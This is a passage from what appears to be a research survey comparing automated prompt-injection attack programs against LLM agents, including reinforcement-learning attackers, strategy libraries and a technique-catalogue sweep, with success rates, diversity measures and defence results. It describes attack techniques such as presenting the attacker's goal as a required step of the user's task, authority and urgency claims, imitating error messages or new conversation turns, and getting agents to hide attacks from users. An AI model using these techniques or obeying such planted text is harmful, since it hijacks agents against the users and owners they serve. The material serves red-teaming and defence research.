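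Each round starts with a successful attack from one cell and a randomly chosen cell to improve. A language model compares the agent's runs for both, identifies why one attack succeeded and the other fell short, and writes a new attack for the chosen cell. After the agent runs on the new attack, a judge model rates the result at one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it partly achieved the harm, or it fully achieved it. This graded score gives the search more information than a yes or no would.

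T-MAP also builds a graph that records, for each pair of consecutive tool calls, how often the step succeeded or failed, and why. If sending a message has worked six times out of eight after a contact lookup, but has failed every time directly after a file search because there was no recipient, the model can plan to look up a contact first in its next attack. T-MAP learns these links from runs, whereas HarmFlow infers them from tool descriptions before testing.

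The main experiment tested GPT-5-mini agents in five tool environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. T-MAP and three of its four baselines made 300 attacks in each environment. All five methods used the same 64 cells, and the success rate is the share of cells whose best attack fully achieved the intended harm.

| Method | Full success, average over five environments |
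|---|---|
| Write one attack per cell | 1.9% |
| Keep writing independent attacks | 10.0% |
| Revise each cell's attack after its own failures | 15.6% |
| Evolve attacks across cells without analysing the runs | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 57.8% |

The lists of risks and styles implicitly contain attacker expertise, but here they achieved little without feedback, as 300 independent attempts filled only a tenth of the cells with successful attacks. In a separate comparison, removing the tool-call graph lowered T-MAP's rate from 58.4% to 45.7%, and removing the analysis of runs lowered it to 49.8%. Without the graph, the share of attacks that ended in tool errors rose from 11% to 20%, so one of the graph's main benefits is to steer the search away from calls that can't work.

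*T-MAP* doesn't test a version without the two lists, so the experiments don't show whether the search would find comparable variety by itself. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the attacks, diagnosed the failures and judged the results. Human ratings of 96 runs agreed well with the judge's (correlation 0.83).

### Training an attacker by reward

In reinforcement learning, feedback changes the attacker model itself. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write injections. For each scenario it writes a group of K attacks, and attack i earns a reward r<sub>i</sub> of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training method compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

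A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / σ.

The attacker then becomes more likely to write texts with a positive A<sub>i</sub> and less likely to write texts with a negative one. If one attack in eight succeeds, its A<sub>i</sub> is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every A<sub>i</sub> is zero (a small constant in the full formula prevents division by zero), and the group provides no information about what to write next. The method also rewards varied output when successes are rare, but this only keeps the attacker trying different texts.

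A group is therefore informative only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>K</sup> − s<sup>K</sup>.

For groups of eight, the chance is 0.8% when s is 0.1%, 15% when s is 2%, and 99% when s is 50%. Against the strongest models, s was so close to zero that training never started.

Yin, Jin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. They trained it on AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios and evaluated it on all 560 AgentDyn scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded. The "final target" is the model named in the column heading.

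| Training targets, in order | Success against GPT-5.6-Luna | Success against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, final target | 1.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano, final target | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

These averages include the scenarios used for training. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the full series reached a success rate of 58.3% on the training scenarios, 45.0% on daily-life scenarios and 31.7% on shopping. Much of the skill therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks. It also carried over to six models the attacker had never trained against, with success rates from 21.8% to 95.4%.

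The choice of intermediate targets matters a lot, but a tester can make it without relying on expert judgment by freezing the attacker before each stage and checking whether it ever succeeds against the next model. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed against GPT-5.6-Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After training on GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34, across only 11 of the 180 scenarios. Those successes were enough for training against Terra to work.

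### A strategy that training rediscovered

The attacker works from a fixed prompt that gives it the user's task, the attacker's goal and the place where its text will appear. The prompt also includes instructions to override the current task and to sound authoritative and urgent. PIAtlas lists authority claims and urgency as techniques, so the prompt contains some attack expertise, although Yin and colleagues write that it states only the objective and doesn't prescribe a strategy.

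That expertise achieved almost nothing without training. Given the same prompt, an untrained Qwen3-4B never succeeded against five of the six unfamiliar models, and it succeeded in only 0.2% of scenarios against the sixth. Training also changed the style of attack. In a published example, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini tries to cancel the user's task. The later attackers keep that task and present their own goal as a step that must come first.

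VeriGrey's designers wrote this strategy into their instruction by hand, but here the attacker arrived at it by trial and error, without being told to use it. Damianakis and Psounis found the pattern beyond the published example. Over 99% of the finished attacker's successful texts against Qwen3.6-35B presented the goal as a step of the user's task. Over 99% also claimed authority, as the prompt had asked. Search can therefore rediscover a piece of human expertise, but an early suggestion may also survive because nothing in training discourages it.

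### Self-play and the narrowing of attacks

GPT-Red, an attacker model OpenAI uses internally, learns by self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve by competing with each other. As the defender learns to resist one attack, the attacker has to find others, so it faces increasingly difficult targets without anyone hand-picking a series of models.

Even so, GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, as Damianakis and Psounis recount. The reward can cause this. Suppose one strategy succeeds in 30% of attempts and nine others in 5% each. Training makes the attacker use the best strategy more often and the others less. Once it stops writing a certain kind of attack, it can't discover that a changed defender has become vulnerable to those attacks.

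OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red against varied defenders and requiring it not to settle into a single style. The PIMiner paper, by Wang and colleagues, says this training takes about as much computing power as a full reinforcement-learning stage in the training of a frontier model. OpenAI has released neither the model nor its detailed training recipe, so outsiders can't remove parts of the system to see which ones supply its expertise.

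### Search that keeps notes

An option that needs fewer resources is to leave the attacker model unchanged and have it revise its attacks using feedback on what went wrong. PAIR, an early method of this kind, stores only its attempts on the current scenario. PIMiner also keeps a summary of what has worked so far against the current model and benchmark, and a strategy library that it carries over to new models and benchmarks.

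The library starts as a blank form with fields for the situations a strategy suits, a general template, examples and known failures. After each batch of scenarios, a language model sorts the successful attacks into those that fit an existing strategy, those that show a strategy applies more widely, and those that need a new entry. Repeated failures lead to added warnings and narrower recommended uses for a strategy. For each new scenario, another model selects up to three entries, and the attacker has ten attempts.

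Wang and colleagues built the library using four target models and 20 scenarios each from AgentDojo and IPI Arena, a benchmark based on a public attack competition. They then tested PIMiner on 30 other AgentDojo scenarios and 21 other IPI Arena scenarios.

| Target | AgentDojo, success within ten attempts | IPI Arena, success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
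| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Of these four, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been a training target, so the strategies transfer between models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded once on each benchmark. Removing both longer memories lowered the average success rate on IPI Arena by about 20 points with one attacker model and 18 with another. The library also raised PAIR's success rate from 14% to 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target.

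A strategy library can also become narrow. Damianakis and Psounis report that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of its examples.

*AutoDojo* (2026) also uses a language model to improve attacks, and produces injections that testers can reuse across scenarios. It chooses from an open-ended menu of strategies, to which testers can also add their expertise. In some tests against defended agents, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, while AutoDojo's sometimes did, in one case more than half the time. Three defences that control the agent's actions from outside the model (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept AutoDojo's success rate below 10%. Rewording an injection doesn't help if the surrounding software blocks the harmful action, so a search over texts alone is a poor test of such defences.

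The head-to-head tests of PIMiner, AutoDojo and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker against AutoPI bear on how many kinds of weakness each finds. Their published methods already show how differently expertise enters each search:

| Program | What its designers supplied | What examples and models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | a collection of attack templates; five ways to alter them | benchmark scenarios for scoring; a helper model's writing skill |
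| VeriGrey | the instruction to link the two tasks | AgentDojo's standard attack; the user's request |
| T-MAP | the choice of risks and styles; four levels of success | DeepSeek-V3.2's ability to write, diagnose and judge attacks |
| *Climbing the Hill* | a prompt that suggests authority and urgency; the pool of training targets | GitHub scenarios; what Qwen3-4B already knew |
| PIMiner | the fields of the strategy form; rules for sorting results | scenarios from the two test benchmarks; a frontier model's knowledge |

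### What the attacker model already knows

The hardest expertise to remove is what the attacker model learned in pretraining. Its training text may include papers on prompt injection, lists of jailbreaks and accounts of fraud. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PIMiner's strategies derive from publicly documented attack methods. An attacker that starts with an empty strategy library can therefore still have knowledge of attacks, and a strategy it produces may have been recalled by the model rather than rediscovered by the program.

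In *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025), the test program prompted a language model to write a page about a suspicious-activity alert that would get a browsing assistant to click a certain link. The prompt named no persuasion technique, but the model wrote an urgent security notice and hid the instruction from human readers. Cohen also reports that a stronger attacker model reached its first success 3.3 times faster than smaller open models.

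This suggests that pretraining matters, but the measurements are preliminary and not very consistent with each other. Cohen's formula for the stronger attackers predicts that 90% of attacks evade the browsers' defences by the tenth round, but the reported failure rates are 58% to 74%. A stronger model may also be better at learning from failures, even if it knows no more about attacks.

None of the ablations separates these two abilities. A clean test would need an attacker model that writes and reasons well but has never read about prompt injection. Models trained before the subject existed are too weak by current standards, and filtering every relevant text out of a modern model's training data would be difficult. A more practical test is to run the same search program with several attacker models and compare each model's first attempts, made before any feedback, with its later ones. The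 first attempts would show roughly what each model can do without the search, and the improvement would show how much the search adds.

### Search against published defences, and against people

*The Attacker Moves Second* remains the broadest test of adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, and their attacks succeeded in over 90% of cases against most of them. They used general methods (gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning and language-model-guided search) and adapted them to each defence. The attacks succeeded in at least 95% of cases against the two defences that mark or repeat text, as Damianakis and Psounis note, and also against a detector and a model trained to ignore injections.

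These results also reflect the skill of experienced researchers, who chose the methods, tuned them and decided where to apply them. No ablation removes this hidden expertise, so the results don't show that search can do without expertise.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario they faced and did better than the automated search.

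PIMiner's results seem to point the other way. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IPI Arena, its first attempt succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios, while human competitors averaged only 1.0% per attempt. But PIMiner had already practised on this model and on other scenarios from the benchmark, and the human average includes everyone's failed experiments. Attackers with a low success rate per attempt can also succeed in almost every scenario if they try enough times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts on the same scenario would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

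## Which approach finds more kinds of weakness?

An attack program that breaks most of its test scenarios with a single trick has a high success rate but reveals only one weakness. The most direct evidence on whether attacker knowledge helps find more weaknesses comes from AutoPI, which works through the PIAtlas catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three search programs and counted the techniques that succeeded for each. AutoPI's sweep of the catalogue succeeded with more techniques, but the strongest search program broke about twice as many scenarios.

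### Why a high success rate can go with few techniques

Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of an attacker's successes that use technique i. The chance that technique i appears at least once in n successes is 1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. Adding these chances over all techniques gives the expected number of different techniques:

E(n) = Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>).

PIAtlas has 34 techniques. Suppose one attacker uses all of them equally often, while another uses one technique in 90% of its successes and the other 33 equally often in the remaining 10%.

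| Successes | Techniques seen, all equally likely | Techniques seen, one takes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 34.0 | 32.4 |

The second attacker needs about 970 successes to show as many techniques as the first shows in 100. Real attacks often combine techniques, so the shares can add up to more than 100%, but the formula still holds. It assumes that the shares stay fixed, so it overestimates how many techniques an attacker will show if it concentrates on fewer of them during training.

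### How AutoPI searches

AutoPI attacks each scenario separately, in up to three phases:

1. **Seed.** It tries an existing attack text. On AgentDojo, this is the benchmark's own standard attack.
2. **Sweep.** For each of the 132 sub-techniques, a language model called the generator receives a definition, usually with an example, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal. It writes one short line that uses the sub-technique.
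3. **Refinement.** A judge model reads the transcript of a failed attempt, picks a reason from a fixed list (for example, that the agent treated the text as data) and adds a sentence of explanation. The generator then writes a different variant of the same sub-technique.

In one Slack scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker wants the colleague to receive a phishing link. The seventh attempt, a line imitating an error message, succeeded.

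AutoPI also draws on expertise from outside its catalogue. The researchers ordered the sweep by their own judgement of which techniques were most likely to work. The generator also receives the document where its line will appear and an instruction to make the line read like a natural step in the agent's work. That instruction resembles the hand-written one that accounted for most of VeriGrey's advantage over a plain fuzzer.

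Damianakis and Psounis tested three versions. The bare sweep tries the seed and one line per sub-technique, for at most 133 attempts per scenario. The full sweep adds three rewrites of every failed line, for at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. Seed refinement rewrites the seed up to 600 times without using the catalogue. Every version stops at the first success in a scenario.

### Results on AgentDojo

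The three competing methods were the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which was trained by reinforcement learning; PIMiner, which has a strategy library; and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to improve the attacks. All of them attacked agents running on Qwen3.6-35B, the open model that AutoPI also used as its generator and judge.

One program's attempt can take many times as much computing as another's, so the success rates below compare programs given equal GPU time, except AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. Each program was allotted about 51 GPU-hours for the whole benchmark, including any one-time training, to match what the full sweep used. This allowed 41 attempts per scenario for *Climbing the Hill* and 32 for PIMiner. The technique counts come from longer runs, with about 100 attempts per scenario for each rival program.

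| Attacker | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken, without the office workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 5 | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | not supported | 62.2% |
| AutoPI, bare sweep | 26 | 54 | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
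| AutoPI, seed refinement | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 86.9% |

The bare sweep covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while *Climbing the Hill* covered 21 with 788.

Each of the 34 techniques worked for AutoPI's full sweep or for at least one of the three rival search programs. Six worked only for AutoPI, including encoding, switching languages and fictional framing. Breaking the text into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion worked only for a rival. The catalogue included these three, and the sweep tried them without success.

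The rivals' successes were much more alike than the full sweep's. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes, and AutoDojo used five techniques in at least 76% of its successes each. No technique appeared in more than 72% of the full sweep's successes. Damianakis and Psounis measured the distance between two successful attacks as one minus the fraction of their combined techniques that both use. For example, two attacks with three techniques each, two of them in common, have a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The average distance was 0.75 for the full sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for *Climbing the Hill*. AutoPI leads partly because its attacks use fewer techniques each, which makes overlaps less likely.

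The difference is clearest with scenario framing, such as telling the agent that it is in a simulation. The full sweep had 16 successes across all four techniques in this class, while PIMiner and *Climbing the Hill* had one each and AutoDojo had none. An agent's owner who relied on the other methods would have had little reason to suspect this weakness.

The full sweep covered more techniques partly because it made more attempts. After 100 attempts per scenario, it had covered 24 techniques, only two more than PIMiner after the same number. But the full sweep's attempts took much less compute. PIMiner's 100 attempts per scenario took roughly 160 GPU-hours, about three times as many as the full sweep's 529 attempts per scenario.

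### Refining a good attack or sweeping the catalogue

AutoPI's own versions are a closer comparison because they share the same generator, judge and feedback. With 529 attempts each, seed refinement broke more scenarios than the full sweep (67.0% versus 42.9%) but covered fewer techniques (20 versus 31).

Seed refinement stayed close to its seeds. In 99% of its successes, the text still used at least one of the seed's techniques. All 20 techniques it found had appeared by attempt 100, and later attempts broke more scenarios without revealing a new one. The sweep was still finding new techniques after attempt 100.

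On this benchmark, running both versions broke 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques. Seed refinement alone had a success rate only 2.4 percentage points lower, and the sweep alone covered all but one of the techniques.

This comparison favours refinement in one respect, because refinement starts from AgentDojo's standard attack, which was written for these scenarios. On the second benchmark, IPI Arena, the same attack broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts, refining it broke 12, while the full sweep broke 14.

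### A more resistant model and a smaller benchmark

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the attackers succeeded too rarely to rank them. Damianakis and Psounis sampled 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The full sweep broke six, *Climbing the Hill* and PIMiner broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run. The standard attack alone broke four. The full sweep's reported advantage of 20% to 50% in success rate is therefore a difference of one or two scenarios, and the sweep also had more attempts than the other attackers.

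The full sweep's few successes covered five of the six PIAtlas classes, compared with four for *Climbing the Hill*, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. With so few successes, one unusual text can change the ranking. AutoDojo's four successes all used the same text, which simply stated the attacker's goal.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the benchmark behind IPI Arena in their own reports. The released version has 18 scenarios about tool use, 15 about coding and 8 about operating a computer. Each begins in the middle of a conversation. A scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets all its conditions, which often include the agent hiding the attack from the user. On this benchmark the order changed:

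| Attacker on Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken, of 41 | Broken, of the 21 new to PIMiner | Techniques expected in eight successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | 16 | 9 | 16.9 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 15 | 8 | 13.5 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 14 | 10 | 8.8 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | 11 | 7 | 7.4 |

PIMiner had built its strategy library on 20 of these scenarios, so the other 21 give a fairer comparison of success rates. On those, the full sweep led by one scenario, which is too small a difference to mean much.

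The technique counts differ mainly because PIMiner combines more techniques in each attack. Its successful texts used 5.2 techniques on average, and the full sweep's used 1.6. With few successes, long attacks that combine many techniques produce a high count, even if they resemble one another. The same happens when Damianakis and Psounis draw only eight successes from the AgentDojo results, where PIMiner's count is 14.3 techniques and the full sweep's is 10.1. The full sweep's count overtakes PIMiner's at about 60 successes.

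Combining techniques also makes it harder to say which weakness an attack reveals. If a text claims authority, invents a deadline and imitates a tool result, it counts toward coverage of all three techniques, although perhaps only one mattered. The sweep's short lines, with a median of 31 words compared with PIMiner's 112 on AgentDojo, give the owner a clearer idea of what to fix. AutoPI was also at a disadvantage on IPI Arena because its generator refused some of the attacker's goals, and 24% of the sweep attempts produced no usable line.

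### Does the catalogue favour its own program?

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas definitions, and Damianakis and Psounis then measure coverage with the same catalogue. This is circular, because a program that works through a list should do well on a count of items from that list, even if its attacks are no more varied in any other sense. Damianakis and Psounis made three checks.

First, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text in three separate calls, without knowing which program had written it or which technique the program had intended. A label counted if two of the three calls agreed. The labels matched the intended sub-technique for 73% of the 132 successful sweep lines and the intended technique for 78%. The labels therefore don't simply repeat the generator's instructions, unlike those in Rainbow Teaming.

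The labels are imperfect, and a single wrong one can change coverage because one success is enough to count a technique. The provider's safety filter also blocked some labelling calls. This left out about 10% of the scenarios PIMiner broke and 5% of those *Climbing the Hill* broke, which may have hidden a few of their techniques.

The second check compared equal numbers of successes. They used 98, the number of scenarios that the standard attack broke:

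| Attacker | Techniques expected in 98 successes | Techniques in all labelled successes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 31 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 22 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 21 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 16.5 | 21 |
| AutoPI, seed refinement | 14.9 | 20 |

The full sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two and a half. Nearly all of PIMiner's techniques appear in its first 98 successes, and hundreds more successes add fewer than two techniques. The full sweep finds more techniques that rarely succeed. These matter if an attacker could make them reliable, which the experiment did not test. The lead is wider on scenarios that resisted the standard attack, where 132 successes cover 26.0 techniques for the full sweep and 20.8 for PIMiner.

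The third check measured variety without the catalogue. The researchers masked the attacker's goal in each text and used two encoders to measure how far apart the texts were. Across all scenarios, the full sweep and PIMiner produced about equally varied texts with one encoder, and PIMiner's were more varied with the other. On the scenarios that resisted the standard attack, the full sweep's texts were more varied with both. This gives some support outside PIAtlas for AutoPI's greater variety, but less than the technique counts suggest. Encoders also have their own bias, since a change in style can increase the distance between texts without changing how an attack works.

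None of these checks shows how much the catalogue contributed. Damianakis and Psounis did not run AutoPI with a second catalogue, or count its successes in categories that someone else had drawn up. Categories based on different principles might separate successful PIMiner attacks that PIAtlas groups together.

They also didn't run a sweep without the catalogue. The same generator could write 132 lines for each scenario, with instructions to make each line different from the earlier ones but no definitions to work from. This control matters because Zhou and colleagues increased the variety of planned tool paths in their SIRAJ experiments just by showing a model its earlier tests. If the sweep without the catalogue also reached about 26 techniques, most of the bare sweep's variety would come from asking for variety, and the catalogue would mainly be useful for counting.

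The experiment also covers only one kind of weakness. All the attackers took their goals and entry points from the benchmarks, so the results don't show which approach finds more kinds of harm or more ways into the agent. X-AgentRed reports tool coverage and ASPIRE counts distinct vulnerabilities, which address those questions, but neither isolates the effect of encoded knowledge.

### A weakness that general search left underused

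A general search may try a technique without revealing how well it can work. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on tool-use scenarios, allowing 150 attempts. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing in which planted text imitates a new turn in the conversation.

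The general attacker broke 40% of scenarios, while the one restricted to turn injection broke 64%. A perfect general search would do at least as well as the restricted one, because it could choose turn injection whenever that worked best. The general search therefore left a serious weakness largely unexplored within 150 attempts.

This matters because a model is only as robust as its weakest point. Let R<sub>c</sub> be the share of scenarios that a model survives when a strong attacker uses only class c of techniques. If a test covers a set S of classes out of the full set C, then

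min<sub>c in S</sub> R<sub>c</sub> ≥ min<sub>c in C</sub> R<sub>c</sub>.

The lowest survival rate in the test is therefore equal to or higher than the true lowest rate. If a model survives in 90% of scenarios against one class, 80% against a second and 36% against a third, a test that omits the third class gives a minimum of 80%.

The finding supports using knowledge of techniques to direct a search, but it compares the general attacker with one technique that proved effective. A tester who doesn't know in advance which technique will work has to try many. Giving each of PIAtlas's 34 techniques 150 attempts would take 5,100 attempts per scenario. AutoPI's full sweep gives each sub-technique at most four attempts, far fewer than Google DeepMind gave turn injection. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 appeared in none of AutoPI's successes, and some of those might work with more effort.

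### Why variety matters for defences

Developers use successful attacks to train models to resist injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes its automated attacker as a way to find weaknesses that OpenAI can fix before wider deployment. If the attacks are all alike, the model may learn to recognise their shared pattern and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis recount an experiment by L. He and colleagues, who developed a defence called ReTA. Adding attacks from a reinforcement-learning program to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%; the added attacks had clustered around two templates. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also warns that a larger collection may contain the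 same attack many times, and reports that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack.

Anthropic saw a related effect while developing Claude Opus 5.5. Training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. Because this weakness depended on where the injection appeared, testing every technique in PIAtlas through tool results alone would not have revealed it.

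Narrow training sometimes works at first. SecAlign reports that models trained on two simple types of attack also resisted stronger, unfamiliar ones, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. Research on jailbreaks supports broader training more directly. Models resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more attack skills.

Nobody has yet shown that AutoPI's attacks make better training data than those from rival programs. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks. A useful comparison would be to train a separate copy of the same model on an equal number of attacks from each program, then test every copy against techniques absent from all the training sets.

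Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by variety. In their work on ASPIRE, He and colleagues tested three defences. PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, but it eliminated only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

Damianakis and Psounis also replayed AutoPI's successful attacks once each against agents protected by Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the three defences that had largely stopped AutoDojo. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences support, only 7.7%, 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks, respectively, worked again. AutoPI could not adapt its attacks to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better. The defences also reduced the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

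### When does knowledge repay its cost?

Software testers have faced the same choice between careful analysis and many quick tests. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares two idealised testers. Its model divides a program's possible inputs into groups, so that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random tester picks inputs without knowing the groups, so it may test the same group repeatedly, but each test takes only one unit of time. A systematic tester knows the groups and tests each one once, but each test takes c units of time because of the extra analysis.

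The random tester's chance of having reached a group after n tests is 1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, the same expression as for techniques. It slows down as it retests groups it has already reached, while the systematic tester progresses steadily. Suppose 15 of 1,000 equally large groups reveal errors, and a systematic test takes twice as much effort as a random one. After 800 units of effort, the random tester has found about 8 errors and the systematic tester 6. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units, and the systematic tester leads from then on. Knowledge is therefore worth the extra effort per test late in a campaign, when most random tests reveal nothing new.

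Böhme and Paul also derived an approximate upper limit on what a systematic test may cost if the goal is to cover a share x of the inputs:

c < 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

For 90% of inputs the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. In the simulations, the systematic tester often had to be considerably faster than this to stay ahead of the random one. It could take longer when the inputs fell into a few huge groups and many tiny ones.

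An attacker that favours one technique creates a similar imbalance. To see 31 of 34 techniques on average, an attacker that uses them all equally needs about 81 successes. An ideal systematic tester needs 31, so it can spend up to 81 / 31 ≈ 2.6 times as much effort on each success without using more effort overall. If one technique accounts for 90% of the attacker's successes, the attacker needs about 790 and the limit rises to about 25 times, so knowledge of other techniques justifies more effort when the attacker's search is narrower.

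AutoPI's tests use less compute than the other methods' tests, even though they draw on more written knowledge. One attempt takes about 0.6 GPU-seconds, compared with 1.8 for *Climbing the Hill*, 2.9 for AutoDojo and 14.4 for PIMiner, excluding training. People did the analysis when they wrote the catalogue, so AutoPI needs only a short call to the generator for each line, whereas PIMiner's attacker generates about ten thousand tokens per attempt.

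An approach that uses little compute per attempt can still use a lot per success. In 51 GPU-hours each, *Climbing the Hill* broke about 798 scenarios and AutoPI's full sweep about 406, or roughly 230 and 450 GPU-seconds per broken scenario. The ratio of about 2 is below the limit of 2.6, but that limit assumes a systematic tester never repeats a technique, and AutoPI's 406 successes covered only 31 techniques. The measured results are therefore a better guide here than the idealised model. With the same compute, an owner could use the sweep to find at least ten more techniques or *Climbing the Hill* to break nearly twice as many scenarios.

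The bare sweep covered 26 techniques in about 15 GPU-hours. Rewriting each failed line three times took another 36 GPU-hours and added only five techniques, but it raised the share of broken scenarios from 24.4% to 42.9%.

These figures exclude the work of building PIAtlas but include an estimated 78 GPU-hours of training for *Climbing the Hill*. Both steps are done only once, and an owner can skip them by downloading the finished catalogue or attacker. If the training were also excluded, *Climbing the Hill* could make 100 attempts per scenario within the same budget, which would raise its success rate from 84.1% to 87.4%.

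Böhme and Paul proposed a tester that starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once that is likely to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, it generally did about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed both. The equivalent for an agent would be to refine a strong seed until new techniques stop appearing, which happened within 100 attempts on AgentDojo, and then work through the catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis suggest a similar order but have not tested it.

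## When does supplied expertise mislead the tester?

Attacker knowledge is brittle if a tester's results get sharply worse when the target departs from what the knowledge assumes. This happens because the tester relies on knowledge that doesn't fit the target. Incomplete knowledge isn't necessarily brittle, because a tester who lacks one technique but keeps searching does no worse than a tester with no catalogue of techniques.

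Let s<sub>0</sub> be the tester's success rate without the knowledge, s<sub>+</sub> the rate with knowledge that fits the target, and s<sub>−</sub> the rate with knowledge that doesn't. If the knowledge fits a share q of targets, supplying it changes the average success rate by

q (s<sub>+</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>) − (1 − q) (s<sub>0</sub> − s<sub>−</sub>).

Suppose knowledge that fits the target raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, and knowledge that doesn't fit lowers it to 35%. Supplying the knowledge then helps on average only if it fits more than 15/35, or about 43%, of targets.

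### Four mistakes about the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant can also create public links to files, but the tester's planning model lacks that action. After the owner blocks outside addresses in the sharing tool, the planner reports that no route to the contract remains, even though a planted email could still get the assistant to create a link. The missing action is hard to notice because it produces a clean report instead of a failed test.

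A false precondition can also hide an attack. If the model wrongly lists the user's confirmation as a precondition for every file share, the planner may drop every route through the sharing tool. If the model instead omits a confirmation that the tool does require, attacks keep stopping at the same step. X-AgentRed can use those failed runs to add the missing precondition, but it can't correct a false one that kept it from trying an attack.

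Irrelevant advice uses up attempts. The tester might search a knowledge base for attacks on mail assistants and retrieve an entry about hiding text in a web page's code, although the assistant being tested reads mail as plain text. If a well-aimed attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. If the advice wastes 15 of them, the chance falls to 41%.

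A starting template can also come from the wrong setting. A text that imitates a Slack notification looks out of place in a mailbox, and a search that only rewords it may never change the format. AutoPI's seed from AgentDojo, for instance, succeeded in none of the 41 scenarios on IPI Arena.

### When only the addresses change

The most direct evidence on these mistakes comes from experiments in which the LLM agent is the tester, not the target, and attacks websites and company networks that run conventional software.

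In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) isolated one cause of brittleness. They trained attack programs on five versions of a simulated company network with 11 hosts, then tested them on a sixth. Only the network addresses differed between versions. Programs that depended on particular addresses did much worse on the sixth version, although every route through the network still existed. A program that replaced each address with a description, such as "a host with port 22 open", did substantially better. Prompted language models did best on the new version, but they needed more computing power and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

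These programs had learned their knowledge, but people can make the same mistake when they write rules. If a rule names the sharing tool instead of covering "any tool that gives outsiders access to a file", it stops applying when a developer renames the tool.

### CheckMate: a planner that learns during the attack

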